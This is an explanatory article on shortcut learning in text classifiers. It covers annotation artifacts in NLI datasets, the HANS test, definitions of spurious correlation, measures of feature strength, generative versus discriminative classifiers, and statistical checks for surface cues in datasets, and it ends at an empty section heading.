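# Shortcut learning in text classifiers and the use of style-controlled synthetic counterfactuals to prevent it

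## How a text classifier learns the wrong thing

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam, favourable or unfavourable review, or safe or unsafe request. Its developers collect example texts, attach the correct label to each, and run a training procedure that adjusts the program until its answers match the labels. These labelled examples are the only description of the task the program receives, and they can fit more than one task.

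Suppose a classifier must separate computer code from prose, and all the code in its training set is in Spanish while all the prose is in English. It could label every training text correctly by detecting either code or Spanish. A post on the forum LessWrong, *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, reports an experiment on this case. The researchers fine-tuned (trained further) a language model on Spanish code and English prose, and when they then gave it Spanish prose and English code, it sorted the new texts by language.

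Nothing went wrong in the training itself. Training minimises a number called the loss. For N example texts x with labels y, and a classifier f, the procedure looks for the version of f that makes this average as small as possible:

(1/N) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The loss on one example is small when f gives the correct label a high probability, and large otherwise. The formula includes the texts and their labels, but not the reasons for the labels. Two rules that give the same answers on all N examples therefore have the same loss, however differently they would behave on other texts. Which rule the model learns depends on factors outside the formula, such as how readily it picks up each cue. The same problem can arise when the losses are only close. If a detector of Spanish were right on 98 examples in 100, only the other two would push training away from it.

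The *intended property* is what the classifier is supposed to detect, here code. A *surface cue* is a feature of the text that does not determine the correct label, such as a word, the length, the format, the tone, or, in this case, the language. A *spurious correlation* is an association between a surface cue and the label that holds in the training data but can fail elsewhere. A *shortcut* is a surface cue that a trained classifier relies on because it predicted the label in training. A classifier trained on a dataset with a spurious correlation may not learn the corresponding shortcut.

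Shortcut learning also occurs outside text. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collected cases from across machine learning and treated them as one phenomenon. Image classifiers recognised cows on grassland but failed on cows at the beach. A system that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate. In text, shortcut learning was first well documented in a single task.

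### Annotation artifacts

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. The hypothesis may follow from the premise (entailment), conflict with it (contradiction), or do neither (neutral). If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", then "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction. Because the label depends on both sentences, a classifier that receives only the hypothesis should do little better than always guessing the most common label, which is right about a third of the time.

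To build the two largest datasets for the task, SNLI and MultiNLI (MNLI), crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier that treats text as an unordered bag of words and word pairs, using the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% right on SNLI, where always guessing the most common label gets 34.3%, and about 53% on MNLI, where the same baseline gets 35%.

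The cause is how people write when they have to produce many sentences quickly. To contradict a premise, workers often used negation, so "nobody", "no" and "never" became signs of contradiction. To write a neutral hypothesis, they added a purpose or a cause. For entailments, they generalised ("dog" became "animal") or deleted words, which made these hypotheses short. In SNLI, 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven words or fewer, while the median neutral one has nine. Gururangan and colleagues called such patterns *annotation artifacts* and traced some of them to SNLI's instructions, whose worked example already contained "animals", "outdoors" and the purpose clause "to catch a stick".

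This problem does not make any individual label wrong, so checking the labels one by one would not reveal it. Deleting the offending examples is not a simple fix either. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word only in the other two classes, so its presence then predicts that the pair is *not* a contradiction.

*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak et al., 2018) applied the same kind of test to ten datasets at about the same time. Its hypothesis-only classifier clearly beat guessing the most common label on six of them and gained nothing on the other four. It reached 69.0% on SNLI and 86.6% on SPR, a dataset converted automatically from linguistic annotations, where the best published result for any system was 80.6%. The lists of telltale words make general knowledge a poor explanation for most of the SNLI result, although it could account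 for some of the classifier's success, because a hypothesis may be implausible on its own.

Examples written by language models also contain artifacts. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), two hypothesis-only classifiers trained on SNLI scored 64% and 72% on SNLI's test examples, but 82% and 88% on examples that GPT-4 wrote.

Full classifiers, which receive both sentences, may not use a cue just because it is available. Gururangan and colleagues split the test examples into those their hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"). The best of three full systems scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. This gap suggests that the system uses the cue, but the hard examples may also be hard for other reasons, and 72.7% is far above guessing. A sharper test needs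 examples on which the shortcut and the intended property give opposite answers.

### The word-overlap test

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS. They mainly suspected models of using the lexical overlap heuristic, a rule that answers "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. The rule gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong answer if the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge". Of two narrower versions of the rule, one applies when the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, and the other when it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise.

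Training on MNLI encourages the overlap shortcut. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples in which the overlap rule gives the correct answer and 261 in which it does not. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could classify them correctly by learning a second shortcut (negation on one side only means contradiction) and still keep the overlap rule.

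For each of the three heuristics, HANS has five sentence templates where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, with 1,000 examples per template. McCoy and colleagues trained four kinds of model on MNLI, including BERT, a pretrained language model that was then the state of the art. BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, all four models were nearly perfect when the correct label was "entailment", but mostly scored below 10% when it was "non-entailment", where chance is 50%. BERT scored 0% on examples where the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

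The models were probably capable of handling the HANS examples. Earlier tests had found that BERT distinguishes subjects from objects well enough to handle verb agreement. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training set, increasing its size by about 8%, most of the models did very well. The improvement only partly extended to templates they had left out of the added examples. BERT handled some of these but scored 0% on others.

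The size of the fault is harder to determine. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) tested RoBERTa-large, a stronger successor to BERT, on two sets of high-overlap examples whose correct label is not entailment. It scored 56.2% on those from HANS and 93.6% on those from MNLI's own development set. HANS contains constructions that are rare in MNLI, so a low score on it reflects both reliance on overlap and unfamiliar grammar. HANS is therefore better evidence that the shortcut exists than of how much models rely on it.

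*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests more directly whether a classifier relies on a cue. It uses a language model to edit the cue out of an MNLI example while keeping the relation between the two sentences, then measures how far the classifier's prediction moves. Of ten cues that correlate with a label, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six, including word overlap. On a sentiment task, the same procedure found cues that correlated with a label but no reliance on any of them.

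MNLI's cues still help large language models, not only the smaller classifiers of 2018 and 2019. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) deleted all nouns from test examples, which often makes them impossible for a person to label. Systems that answered without reasoning first kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, a dataset whose hypotheses had to fool strong models. The language models might have memorised MNLI from their training data, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also collected 368 new examples. All eight language models they tested kept more of their accuracy on new examples written in MNLI's style than on new examples written without its cues, a difference that memorisation cannot explain. Most of these models were given only instructions and were not fine-tuned on MNLI, so the finding shows more about which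 shortcuts work on the dataset than about what models learn from training on it. The one model that reasoned before answering kept about as much of its accuracy on ANLI as on MNLI, but it was tested on only 400 examples of each.

### Occurrence, style and concept

Classifiers can use other shortcuts besides telltale words and word overlap. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) sorts shortcuts in text into three kinds. An *occurrence* shortcut is the presence of a particular word, any of its synonyms, or any member of a category such as country names. A *style* shortcut is a way of writing. For instance, formal writing can become a shortcut for low ratings if professional critics write formally and give lower ratings than casual reviewers. A *concept* shortcut is a subject the text discusses, or an attitude to that subject, when the label concerns something else.

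To compare the kinds of shortcut, Zhou and colleagues planted each one in existing reviews. They inserted "honestly" into a share of Yelp reviews that rose with the rating, from none of the one-star reviews to all of the five-star ones. For the style shortcuts, they had a language model rewrite the reviews. For the concept shortcuts, the task was to predict a beer's palate rating, and the planted text was about its aroma or appearance. They then tested BERT twice, once with the cue distributed as in training and once with the pattern reversed.

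| Kind of shortcut | Cue tied to high ratings / to low ratings | Accuracy, cue as in training | Accuracy, cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence, one term | "honestly" / no such word | 63.4% | 36.4% |
| Occurrence, synonyms | "frankly speaking" and the like / none | 63.5% | 44.8% |
| Occurrence, category | a country / a city | 65.0% | 38.1% |
| Style, register | formal / casual | 60.8% | 41.5% |
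| Style, author | Shakespeare / Hemingway | 60.4% | 33.3% |
| Concept, occurrence | aroma / appearance | 78.8% | 66.4% |
| Concept, correlation | good aroma / bad aroma | 91.2% | 69.5% |

The first five rows use Yelp reviews with five possible ratings, and the last two use beer reviews with four. Larger models from the Llama family usually lost less than BERT, but a larger model did not always lose less than a smaller one. With "honestly" as the cue, the score of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 barely dropped, while the 13-billion-parameter version fell from 0.72 to 0.16 on the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1). Zhou and colleagues planted these cues at full strength, and the drops generally shrank as they weakened the correlation. The style rows still deserve attention from anyone building a dataset, because a style is spread over the whole text and a search for suspicious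 words can easily miss it.

### Which correlations count as spurious

Almost everything in a text correlates with the label to some degree, and much of it should. By the usual causal definition, a correlation is spurious if changing only the cue would leave the correct label unchanged. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses the example "the pizza was amazing", from a collection whose reviewers happen to like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive sentiment. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative, so only the correlation with "pizza" is spurious. By the same test, a correlation between the language of a program's comments and the label "program" is spurious, because translating the comments from Spanish into English leaves it a program. When changing a cue leaves the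 correct label unchanged, the label is called counterfactually invariant to that cue, a term from *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021). Spurious correlations typically come from a third factor that influences both the text and the label, such as who wrote the review.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take a stricter view in *Competency Problems*. They hold that in tasks that require understanding language, no single word should predict the label by itself, not even "amazing". A competent reader knows that the word also appears in negations and sarcasm, and that sentiment depends on how the words combine. With two labels, the probability of each label given any one word should be exactly one half.

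They also show why real data drifts away from this standard. Suppose a collector draws texts from a perfectly balanced source but throws out a negative text containing "amazing" with probability r. All the positive texts with the word survive, and a fraction 1 − r of the negative ones. The share of positive texts among those with the word is then

½ / (½ + ½(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0.2 that is about 56% instead of 50%. The formula does not depend on the size of the dataset, so collecting more data in the same way makes the bias easier to detect but does not reduce it. The standard test statistic for a deviation from one half is about 1.1 when the word occurs 100 times, which is indistinguishable from noise, and about 11 when it occurs 10,000 times. Gardner and colleagues ran this kind of test on SNLI and found many more suspicious words than earlier analyses had, including ordinary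 words such as "for" and "to". These mild correlations also affect classifiers. When a model trained on SNLI received only a single word as input, it gave the correlated label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the most strongly correlated words than for weakly correlated ones.

Neither definition implies the other. "Pizza" can predict the label even though changing it never changes the label. Eisenstein gives an example where negation is so evenly balanced that neither "isn't" nor "delicious" predicts the label on its own, although changing either one flips the sentiment. Eisenstein also shows that a dataset meets Gardner's standard only if it is perfectly balanced, which hardly any real dataset will be.

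The word "not" is an artifact in NLI data, but no one can label "The differential will not grow" correctly while ignoring it. Joshi and colleagues use two probabilities to distinguish cues like this from cues a classifier should ignore. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the cue changes the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the cue produces the label. A director's name in a film review is low on both, so a classifier should ignore it. "Not" is high on necessity but low on sufficiency, so a classifier should use it only together with its context.

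For someone building a dataset, Gardner's definition is better for finding possible shortcuts, but the causal definition is better for deciding which ones to remove. A computer can run Gardner's single-word test over a whole vocabulary, but the test flags both "amazing" and "pizza". Telling them apart requires judging how an edit would affect the label. Writers need the same judgement to produce a counterfactual pair, which is two texts that differ in the intended property and as little as possible in anything else.

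### Why a test from the same source hides the fault

Developers normally shuffle their labelled examples, train on most of them and test on the rest. This catches a classifier that has memorised its training texts, but not one that has learned a shortcut, because the test examples contain the same cues in the same proportions. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with a small network that learned to distinguish pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed. At least three rules fit the original pictures (shape, position, and the number of white pixels), and no test on pictures of the same kind can show which one the network learned.

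In a widely used corpus of fake news, the genuine articles all come from one news agency, Reuters, and the fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found that a classifier given only each article's subject tag reached a perfect F1 score of 1.0, because the two classes share no tags. Verma then removed the tags, the agency's name (present in 99% of the genuine articles) and the duplicate articles. The score of a simple word-based classifier fell only from 0.994 to 0.981, because the agency's house style remained.

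On LIAR, a collection of fact-checked claims, the same classifier and two others ranked true and false statements barely better than chance. LIAR contains short claims instead of full articles, so some of the drop may come from the change of format. Verma's other test used the training corpus but held out whole topics. The word-based classifier lost 5 points of average precision, a measure of how well it ranks fake articles above genuine ones. DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, lost 13 points, although it had scored 0.9995 on held-out articles from the training topics.

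## Which cue a classifier follows when two predict the label

*What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports that when two features predicted the label equally well in training, neural networks relied more on whichever was easier to read from their activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes an input) before training began. Some networks even relied more on an easy feature than on a harder one that predicted the label better. Predictive power alone therefore does not determine which feature a network uses, as *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) notes. Language models have a similar bias when they learn from rewards instead of labels, according to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023).

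### A rating for each feature

In 2026 researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured this preference using 37 features of text, each with two values. Their experiment with Spanish code and English prose was one of 1,326 such tests. Many of the features concern style, such as whether a passage is formal or casual. Others concern content, such as whether it contains a false claim, gives harmful advice or goes along with a user's mistake (sycophancy). Nine are mechanical marks, including a planted word, all-capital text, and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits so that "test" becomes "t35t".

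Two features with two values each make a grid of four cells. The researchers trained on two opposite cells, where both features predict the label perfectly, and used the other two cells to see which feature the classifier followed. They could build grids for 663 of the 666 possible feature pairs, and each grid gave two tests because either pair of opposite cells can serve as training data. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, using the same topics for both classes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each passage had the right feature values.

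The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. The researchers either fine-tuned the whole model until it answered X or Y correctly, or left it unchanged and trained a *probe*, a small linear classifier, on the model's activations averaged over the passage.

On a held-out text, features A and B imply opposite labels. The researchers took the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of A's label and B's label, and averaged it over the two held-out cells. The result, D(A, B), is positive if the classifier follows A. They then looked for one number per feature, its *feature strength* s, such that

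D(A, B) ≈ s(A) − s(B)

Elo ratings in chess work similarly. Each player has one number, and the expected result depends on the difference between the two players' numbers. If cue A had strength 9 and cue B had strength 4, the difference would be 5 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and the classifier would favour A's label at odds of roughly 150 to 1.

To test the ratings, the researchers left out one pair at a time and predicted its result from the others. For fine-tuning, the predictions explained 74% of the variance in D and were right about the winner in 92.4% of pairs. For probes, the figures were 85% and 96.5%. Differences in length, topic and paragraph layout predicted the winner about as well as chance.

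Language and leetspeak, which mark a passage throughout, ranked among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. The rankings were similar in four other language models of up to 32 billion parameters, correlating with the original at 0.98 to 0.99 for probes and 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning.

A single rating per feature does not fully predict which feature the model will follow. After fine-tuning on confident, happy texts and hedged, sad ones, the model followed mood. When the researchers paired confidence with sadness instead, it followed confidence. They found no explanation for such reversals, which occurred almost only in fine-tuning. The ratings also did not extend straightforwardly from two competing features to six.

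A model can follow the intended property even when a shortcut predicts the label equally well. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) prompted two GPT-3 models with 16 labelled examples in which a second feature matched the labels as well as the intended one did. Both models generally followed sentiment over length, final punctuation or the presence of a particular word. On natural language inference, the model without instruction tuning tended to follow shallow cues such as word overlap, while the instruction-tuned one followed entailment.

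### Why probes follow the larger signal

For probes, the Redwood study has a fairly complete explanation. Suppose one feature moves the average activation from a baseline m by +a or −a, depending on its value, and the other moves it by +b or −b. The two training classes then have average activations of m + a + b and m − a − b. A simple linear probe scores a text along the line that joins these averages, which has the direction a + b. A held-out text that combines the first feature's value from one class with the second feature's value from the other has the activation m + a − b. Measured from the baseline, its score is

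(a − b) · (a + b) = |a|² − |b|²

The probe therefore follows whichever feature shifts the activations more. Real activations are not this additive, but the measured shifts still described probe strength well, even for unusual features such as a planted random string. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives related evidence from small networks that had learned both an easy and a hard feature. When both features were highly predictive, new classifiers trained on the networks' activations relied much more on the easy one.

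Probes trained on ordinary data also follow the wrong signal. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes judged the proficiency of language learners. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they averaged 0.587 on texts from the training source and 0.379 on other collections, where they barely beat the baseline. The researchers argue that the probes had learned cues such as language and topic. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for malicious prompts reached 95–99% on data like their training data but did far worse elsewhere, whether or not the underlying model was instruction-tuned.

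The activation account explains fine-tuning less well. The two methods' rankings of the 37 features correlated at only 0.63, and planted marks were much stronger under fine-tuning than their effect on the average activation would suggest. Activations at the last token, just before the model answers, predicted the fine-tuning strengths better (0.85).

### Naming the intended property

If the intended feature is the weaker one, a developer could try telling the model what to look for. The Redwood researchers added an instruction that defined one feature and told the model to ignore everything else. With fine-tuning, this made the classifier rely more on the named feature in most cases, including most of those where it had previously favored the other feature. The classifier relied less on some of the strongest features when they were named, since its reliance on them had little room to increase.

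Placing the same instruction before the passage hardly affected the probe. The instruction changed the model's answer but not its representation of the passage, and a probe depends only on the representation.

Si and colleagues found that instructions help some models more than others. When the instructions named the rival feature, the instruction-tuned GPT-3 followed it on 54.7% of test examples, up from 30.5%, while the plain model followed it slightly less often. But the instruction-tuned model still followed sentiment when told to use features such as punctuation.

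Making the weaker feature more blatant also shifted fine-tuned classifiers toward it more than it shifted probes. The Redwood researchers rewrote the lying passages so that every sentence was plainly false, and strengthened 32 other features in similar ways. This moved fine-tuned classifiers by 3.7 nats on average, enough to reverse 58% of near-ties but not the clear defeats. Probes moved by 0.22 nats, and the winning feature changed in only one of the 663 probe contests. An unemotional passage claiming that clockwork engines under the Atlantic produce the tides still received the label for unemotional text, although the label for lying would have fit the training data equally well.

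With Qwen3.6-27B, all the safety-related features became stronger under fine-tuning. Harmfulness gained the most, while lying and sycophancy stayed comparatively weak. Naming the feature now worked well even for lying. Probes again improved less, so a developer whose data contains a hard-to-remove correlation has more ways to correct a fine-tuned model than to correct a probe.

The researchers think their overall account is about 80% likely to be right, but that at least one of their conclusions is more likely than not wrong. AI agents did most of the work, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers worry most about the pipeline that generated the passages, which they only spot-checked. They also matched passage lengths in the held-out cells but not in the training cells. The broad ranking is more reliable than any one feature's position in it, especially because most of the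 texts came from a single language model.

### How one word can decide the label

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, traced a shortcut inside GPT-2, an older language model. They fine-tuned it on film reviews and put one actor's name into a few positive reviews and another's into a few negative ones, about 0.3% of the training set. Inserting the "negative" actor into positive test reviews lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 54.3%, and inserting the "positive" actor into negative ones lowered it from 69.9% to 33.4%. With names in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every test review that contained the actor associated with the opposite label.

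The researchers then replaced activations from one run of the model with those from another to see how the answer changed. Most of the effect passed through a few *attention heads*, components that carry information from one position in a text to another. An early layer retrieves information associated with the name, and heads in the late layers carry it to the final position, where it shifts the answer towards a label. In GPT-2, the activations at a word depend only on that word and the text before it. The information a head carries from the name therefore can't reflect the rest of the review, which may contradict it.

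Copying only this pathway from a run with the "negative" actor into a run with a random name reproduced 57% of the damage on positive reviews and 69% of the matching gain on negative ones. Switching off the heads cut the average accuracy loss from 30 points to 6 and barely changed accuracy on unaltered reviews. Eshuijs and colleagues tested only names in film reviews, and a style spread over a whole text may work differently. But their result suggests why fine-tuning picks up planted words that barely affect a passage's average activation. An attention head can single out a word even when averaging dilutes its effect. The Redwood researchers suspected something similar but did not establish it.

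A cue that is easy to read from the activations can still do less harm than another. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) planted two cues in SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled by sentiment. In one version, negative sentences were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In the other, each sentence began with "Speaker 1:" or "Speaker 2:". When capitals matched the label in 99% of the training examples, accuracy on unaltered sentences fell from 93.2% to 49.0% for Llama 3.2 1B and from 91.8% to 60.2% for Gemma 3 1B. With the speaker prefix, Gemma still scored 84.2%.

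Singh attributes the difference to geometry. Within the model, the probe directions for sentiment and capitals were similar, while the direction for the prefix was nearly at right angles to the one for sentiment. This can be only part of the explanation, because the prefix still produced a gap of about 30 points for Llama between sentences with and without it. The experiments also used a single random seed.

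### Classifiers that model the text

The classifiers described so far are *discriminative*. They learn p(y | x), the probability of a label y given a text x. A *generative* classifier learns p(x | y), the probability of the text given each label. It then chooses the label that makes the text most probable, after adjusting for how common each label is. Developers can build one by training a language model to generate each text after a marker for its label.

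Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, argue that generative classifiers offer some protection against shortcuts. A discriminative classifier learns little more from examples it can already label correctly using a shortcut, but a generative classifier keeps learning from them because it has to model every word.

Their text experiment used CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, in which mentions of groups such as Muslims or women correlate with the label. They measured *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the combination of label and surface cue where a classifier does worst. The generative classifier reached 61.4%, against 53.3% for a standard discriminative classifier and 35.7% for a discriminative one with the same architecture as the generative one. Its overall accuracy was lower, at 79.8% compared with about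 91% for both discriminative classifiers.

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, found the opposite on the same collection. Both teams also tried a hybrid that learns to predict the text and then the label, and their findings on it also conflicted.

| Worst-group accuracy on CivilComments | Discriminative | Generative | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, same architecture throughout | 35.7% | 61.4% | 35.4% |
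| Kasa and colleagues, largest models trained from scratch | 42.2% | 36.7% | 54.0% |

Part of the disagreement may come from how the teams chose their final models. Li and colleagues selected for accuracy averaged equally over the two labels, while Kasa and colleagues used a score that gives more weight to the more common label, non-toxic. Kasa and colleagues' smallest generative model scored zero on worst-group accuracy and 88.6% overall, which is what a classifier would get by labeling every comment non-toxic. That model had failed to learn the task, so its zero is not evidence of a shortcut.

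Kasa and colleagues' test of style is closer to the problem a dataset builder faces. They had a language model rewrite SST-2 sentences, mostly putting positive ones into Gen Z slang and negative ones into Shakespearean English, and assigned the styles at random in the test set. When 90% of the training examples followed the pattern, the generative GPT-2 scored near zero on its worst combination of sentiment and style, and the discriminative BERT scored about 27%. Both reportedly had an overall accuracy of about 90%, but GPT-2 could not exceed about 75% on a test set with four equal groups if it scored near zero on one. The 90% figure presumably comes from sentences that kept the training pattern. BERT and GPT-2 also differ in more than their training objective, so the objective may not explain the gap between them.

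For a cleaner comparison, both teams used artificial data containing a reliable feature, noise, and a shortcut that was right 90% of the time. Li and colleagues' generative method put almost no weight on the shortcut after as few as 16 examples, but it did worse than the discriminative method once they made the reliable feature noisier. Kasa and colleagues object that the generative method had an exact solution suited to such data. They trained a generative and a discriminative neural network, both small and nearly equal in size, by the same procedure, and the generative one relied more on the shortcut. Choosing a generative classifier is therefore no substitute for fixing the data, and even the discriminative BERT misclassified almost three quarters of the examples in its worst group in the style test.

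### Breaking the correlation

The Redwood researchers also added counterexamples, which were texts from the two missing cells labelled according to the weaker feature. The effect depended on the number of counterexamples rather than their fraction of the training set. A few dozen would therefore remain just as useful in a larger dataset, but a rule such as "add 1%" might provide too few in a small one.

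In another test, they added a third cell in full and held out the fourth. This moved nearly every classifier towards the intended feature, usually by 10 to 20 nats, and the classifiers labelled the fourth cell correctly in 69% of cases. They failed consistently when the rival feature was more than about 12.7 nats stronger, mostly when the intended feature was a safety-related behaviour such as lying. When the rival feature was leetspeak, adding the third cell made almost no difference.

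When two features were closely matched, about 40% of the fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave almost every text the same label, and retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model followed. One successful run is therefore weak evidence that models trained on a dataset learn the intended property.

If a developer collects deceptive texts in one style and honest texts in another, the classifier will probably learn the style. Adding deceptive texts in the second style still leaves out honest texts in the first, and for lying, as for some other properties, training on three of the four combinations of style and label is often not enough. If all four combinations are equally common, style no longer predicts the label, and a classifier that follows style gets half of its training examples wrong.

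## How to find shortcuts in a dataset and in a trained classifier

Before training a classifier, developers can check which surface cues predict the labels in their data. They can then check which of those cues the trained classifier uses. The data checks come first because they take fewer resources.

### Training a weak model on surface features

The easiest test is to train a simple classifier on information that should not be enough to determine the label. If it beats always guessing the most common label, surface cues probably reveal the label. The hypothesis-only classifiers for natural language inference were tests of this kind. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the procedure in four steps: choose which part of the input to keep, reduce every training and test example to that part, train a new model from scratch, and test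 it on the reduced test examples.

An auditor can look for shortcuts in a dataset of single texts by replacing each text with a few measurements and training a simple classifier on them. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) did this in *Judging by the Cover* for TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 790 questions, many about common misconceptions, each with one true and one false answer. For each answer they recorded the number of negation words, whether it began with a negation, the rate of hedges such as "probably", the number of words, the average word length and the variety of the vocabulary. To tell true answers from false ones, they used a logistic regression, which gives each measurement a weight and adds up the results. They trained it on four fifths of the data and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had been the test set. Both answers to a question were always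 in the same fifth.

This classifier never received the questions, but it labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen true answer higher than a randomly chosen false one, was 0.715, where chance is 0.5. Most of the signal came from negation, since the AUC fell to 0.592 without the two negation measurements.

The same six measurements gave an AUC of 0.973 on HaluEval QA, a benchmark of accurate and hallucinated answers, because the hallucinated answers averaged 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. HaluBench, a later benchmark, has the same problem because 10,000 of its 14,900 examples come from HaluEval QA. The AUC was close to chance on two other question-answering benchmarks, BoolQ (0.525) and PIQA (0.509). It was only 0.591 on SNLI, although classifiers given only the text of the hypothesis do well on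 that dataset. A low AUC from a few measurements is therefore weak evidence that a dataset has no shortcuts.

The margin that should worry a developer is partly a matter of convention. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, built a benchmark for tools that detect fabricated citations. They tested it with a logistic regression on eight features of each citation record, such as the number of authors, the length of the title and whether the record had a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication). The regression scored 58.8%, against 54.2% for always choosing the most common label. Their threshold for leakage is 5 percentage points, so they concluded that this 4.6-point margin was not an exploitable shortcut. But with 1,119 records, the sampling error is only about 1.5 points, so the features probably carry a little information about the label.

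A threshold on overall accuracy can also miss rare cues. If a cue appears in 1% of a balanced dataset and predicts the label perfectly, using it raises accuracy from 50% to only 50.5%. But cues this rare can mislead a classifier. In Eshuijs and colleagues' experiment, actors' names had a significant effect even when they appeared in only 0.1% of the reviews, and names that occasionally occurred with the other label still affected the model.

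Some cues also cannot be detected from any single part of the input. Feng and colleagues showed this by adding one code word to each premise in SNLI and another to each hypothesis. When the premise had code word A, for example, B in the hypothesis meant entailment, D meant neutral and F meant contradiction. With other code words in the premise, the same hypothesis words had different meanings, so no code word predicted the label by itself. A classifier can use this code to label every example correctly, but only if it receives both sentences.

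They also found a case that occurs naturally in SNLI. A BERT model given only the hypotheses scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise, which a person would usually find useless, raised the score to 74.6%, and the model solved 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. A logistic regression on surface measurements can similarly miss combinations of cues because it adds up the cues separately.

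### Tabulating each cue against the label

A surface-only classifier measures how well several cues predict the label together. To find out which cues are responsible, an auditor can count how often each one occurs with each label. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful requests to a chatbot, and the suspected cue is a question mark at the end. The counts here are invented:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
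|---|---|---|
| Ends with a question mark | 300 | 100 |
| Does not end with a question mark | 700 | 900 |

Among requests with the cue, the odds of being harmless are 300 to 100, or 3. Among the others, they are 700 to 900, or about 0.78. The *odds ratio* divides the first figure by the second:

(300 × 900) / (100 × 700) ≈ 3.9

An odds ratio of 1 means the cue and the label are unrelated. Here, a rule that labels requests harmless if they end with a question mark and harmful otherwise would be right on 1,200 of the 2,000 requests, or 60%.

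The odds ratio is useful because it does not depend on how common each label is. If the dataset had ten times as many harmless requests, and the same fraction of them contained a question mark, the share of requests with a question mark that are harmless would rise from 75% to 97%, but the odds ratio would still be 3.9. For a cue that varies by degree, such as length, the auditor can set a cut-off and count the texts above and below it.

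A high odds ratio can arise by chance when the cue is rare. If only eight requests contained some word, six harmless and two harmful, the odds ratio would be about 3.0. Chance alone would make at least six of the eight harmless about 14% of the time. *Fisher's exact test* calculates how often random assignment would give a result at least as uneven as the one observed, keeping the totals of the table fixed.

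According to counts published by Namjoo and colleagues, the word "no" appears in 195 of the 790 true answers in TruthfulQA and 49 of the 790 false ones. The odds ratio computed from these counts is about 5.0. "Nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones, so computing its odds ratio would mean dividing by zero. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to each cell of the two-by-two table, which gives an odds ratio of about 133. These ratios can't show whether negation is spurious here, because many of the questions ask about popular myths and "no" is often part of the correct answer.

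### Checking that the classifier uses the cue

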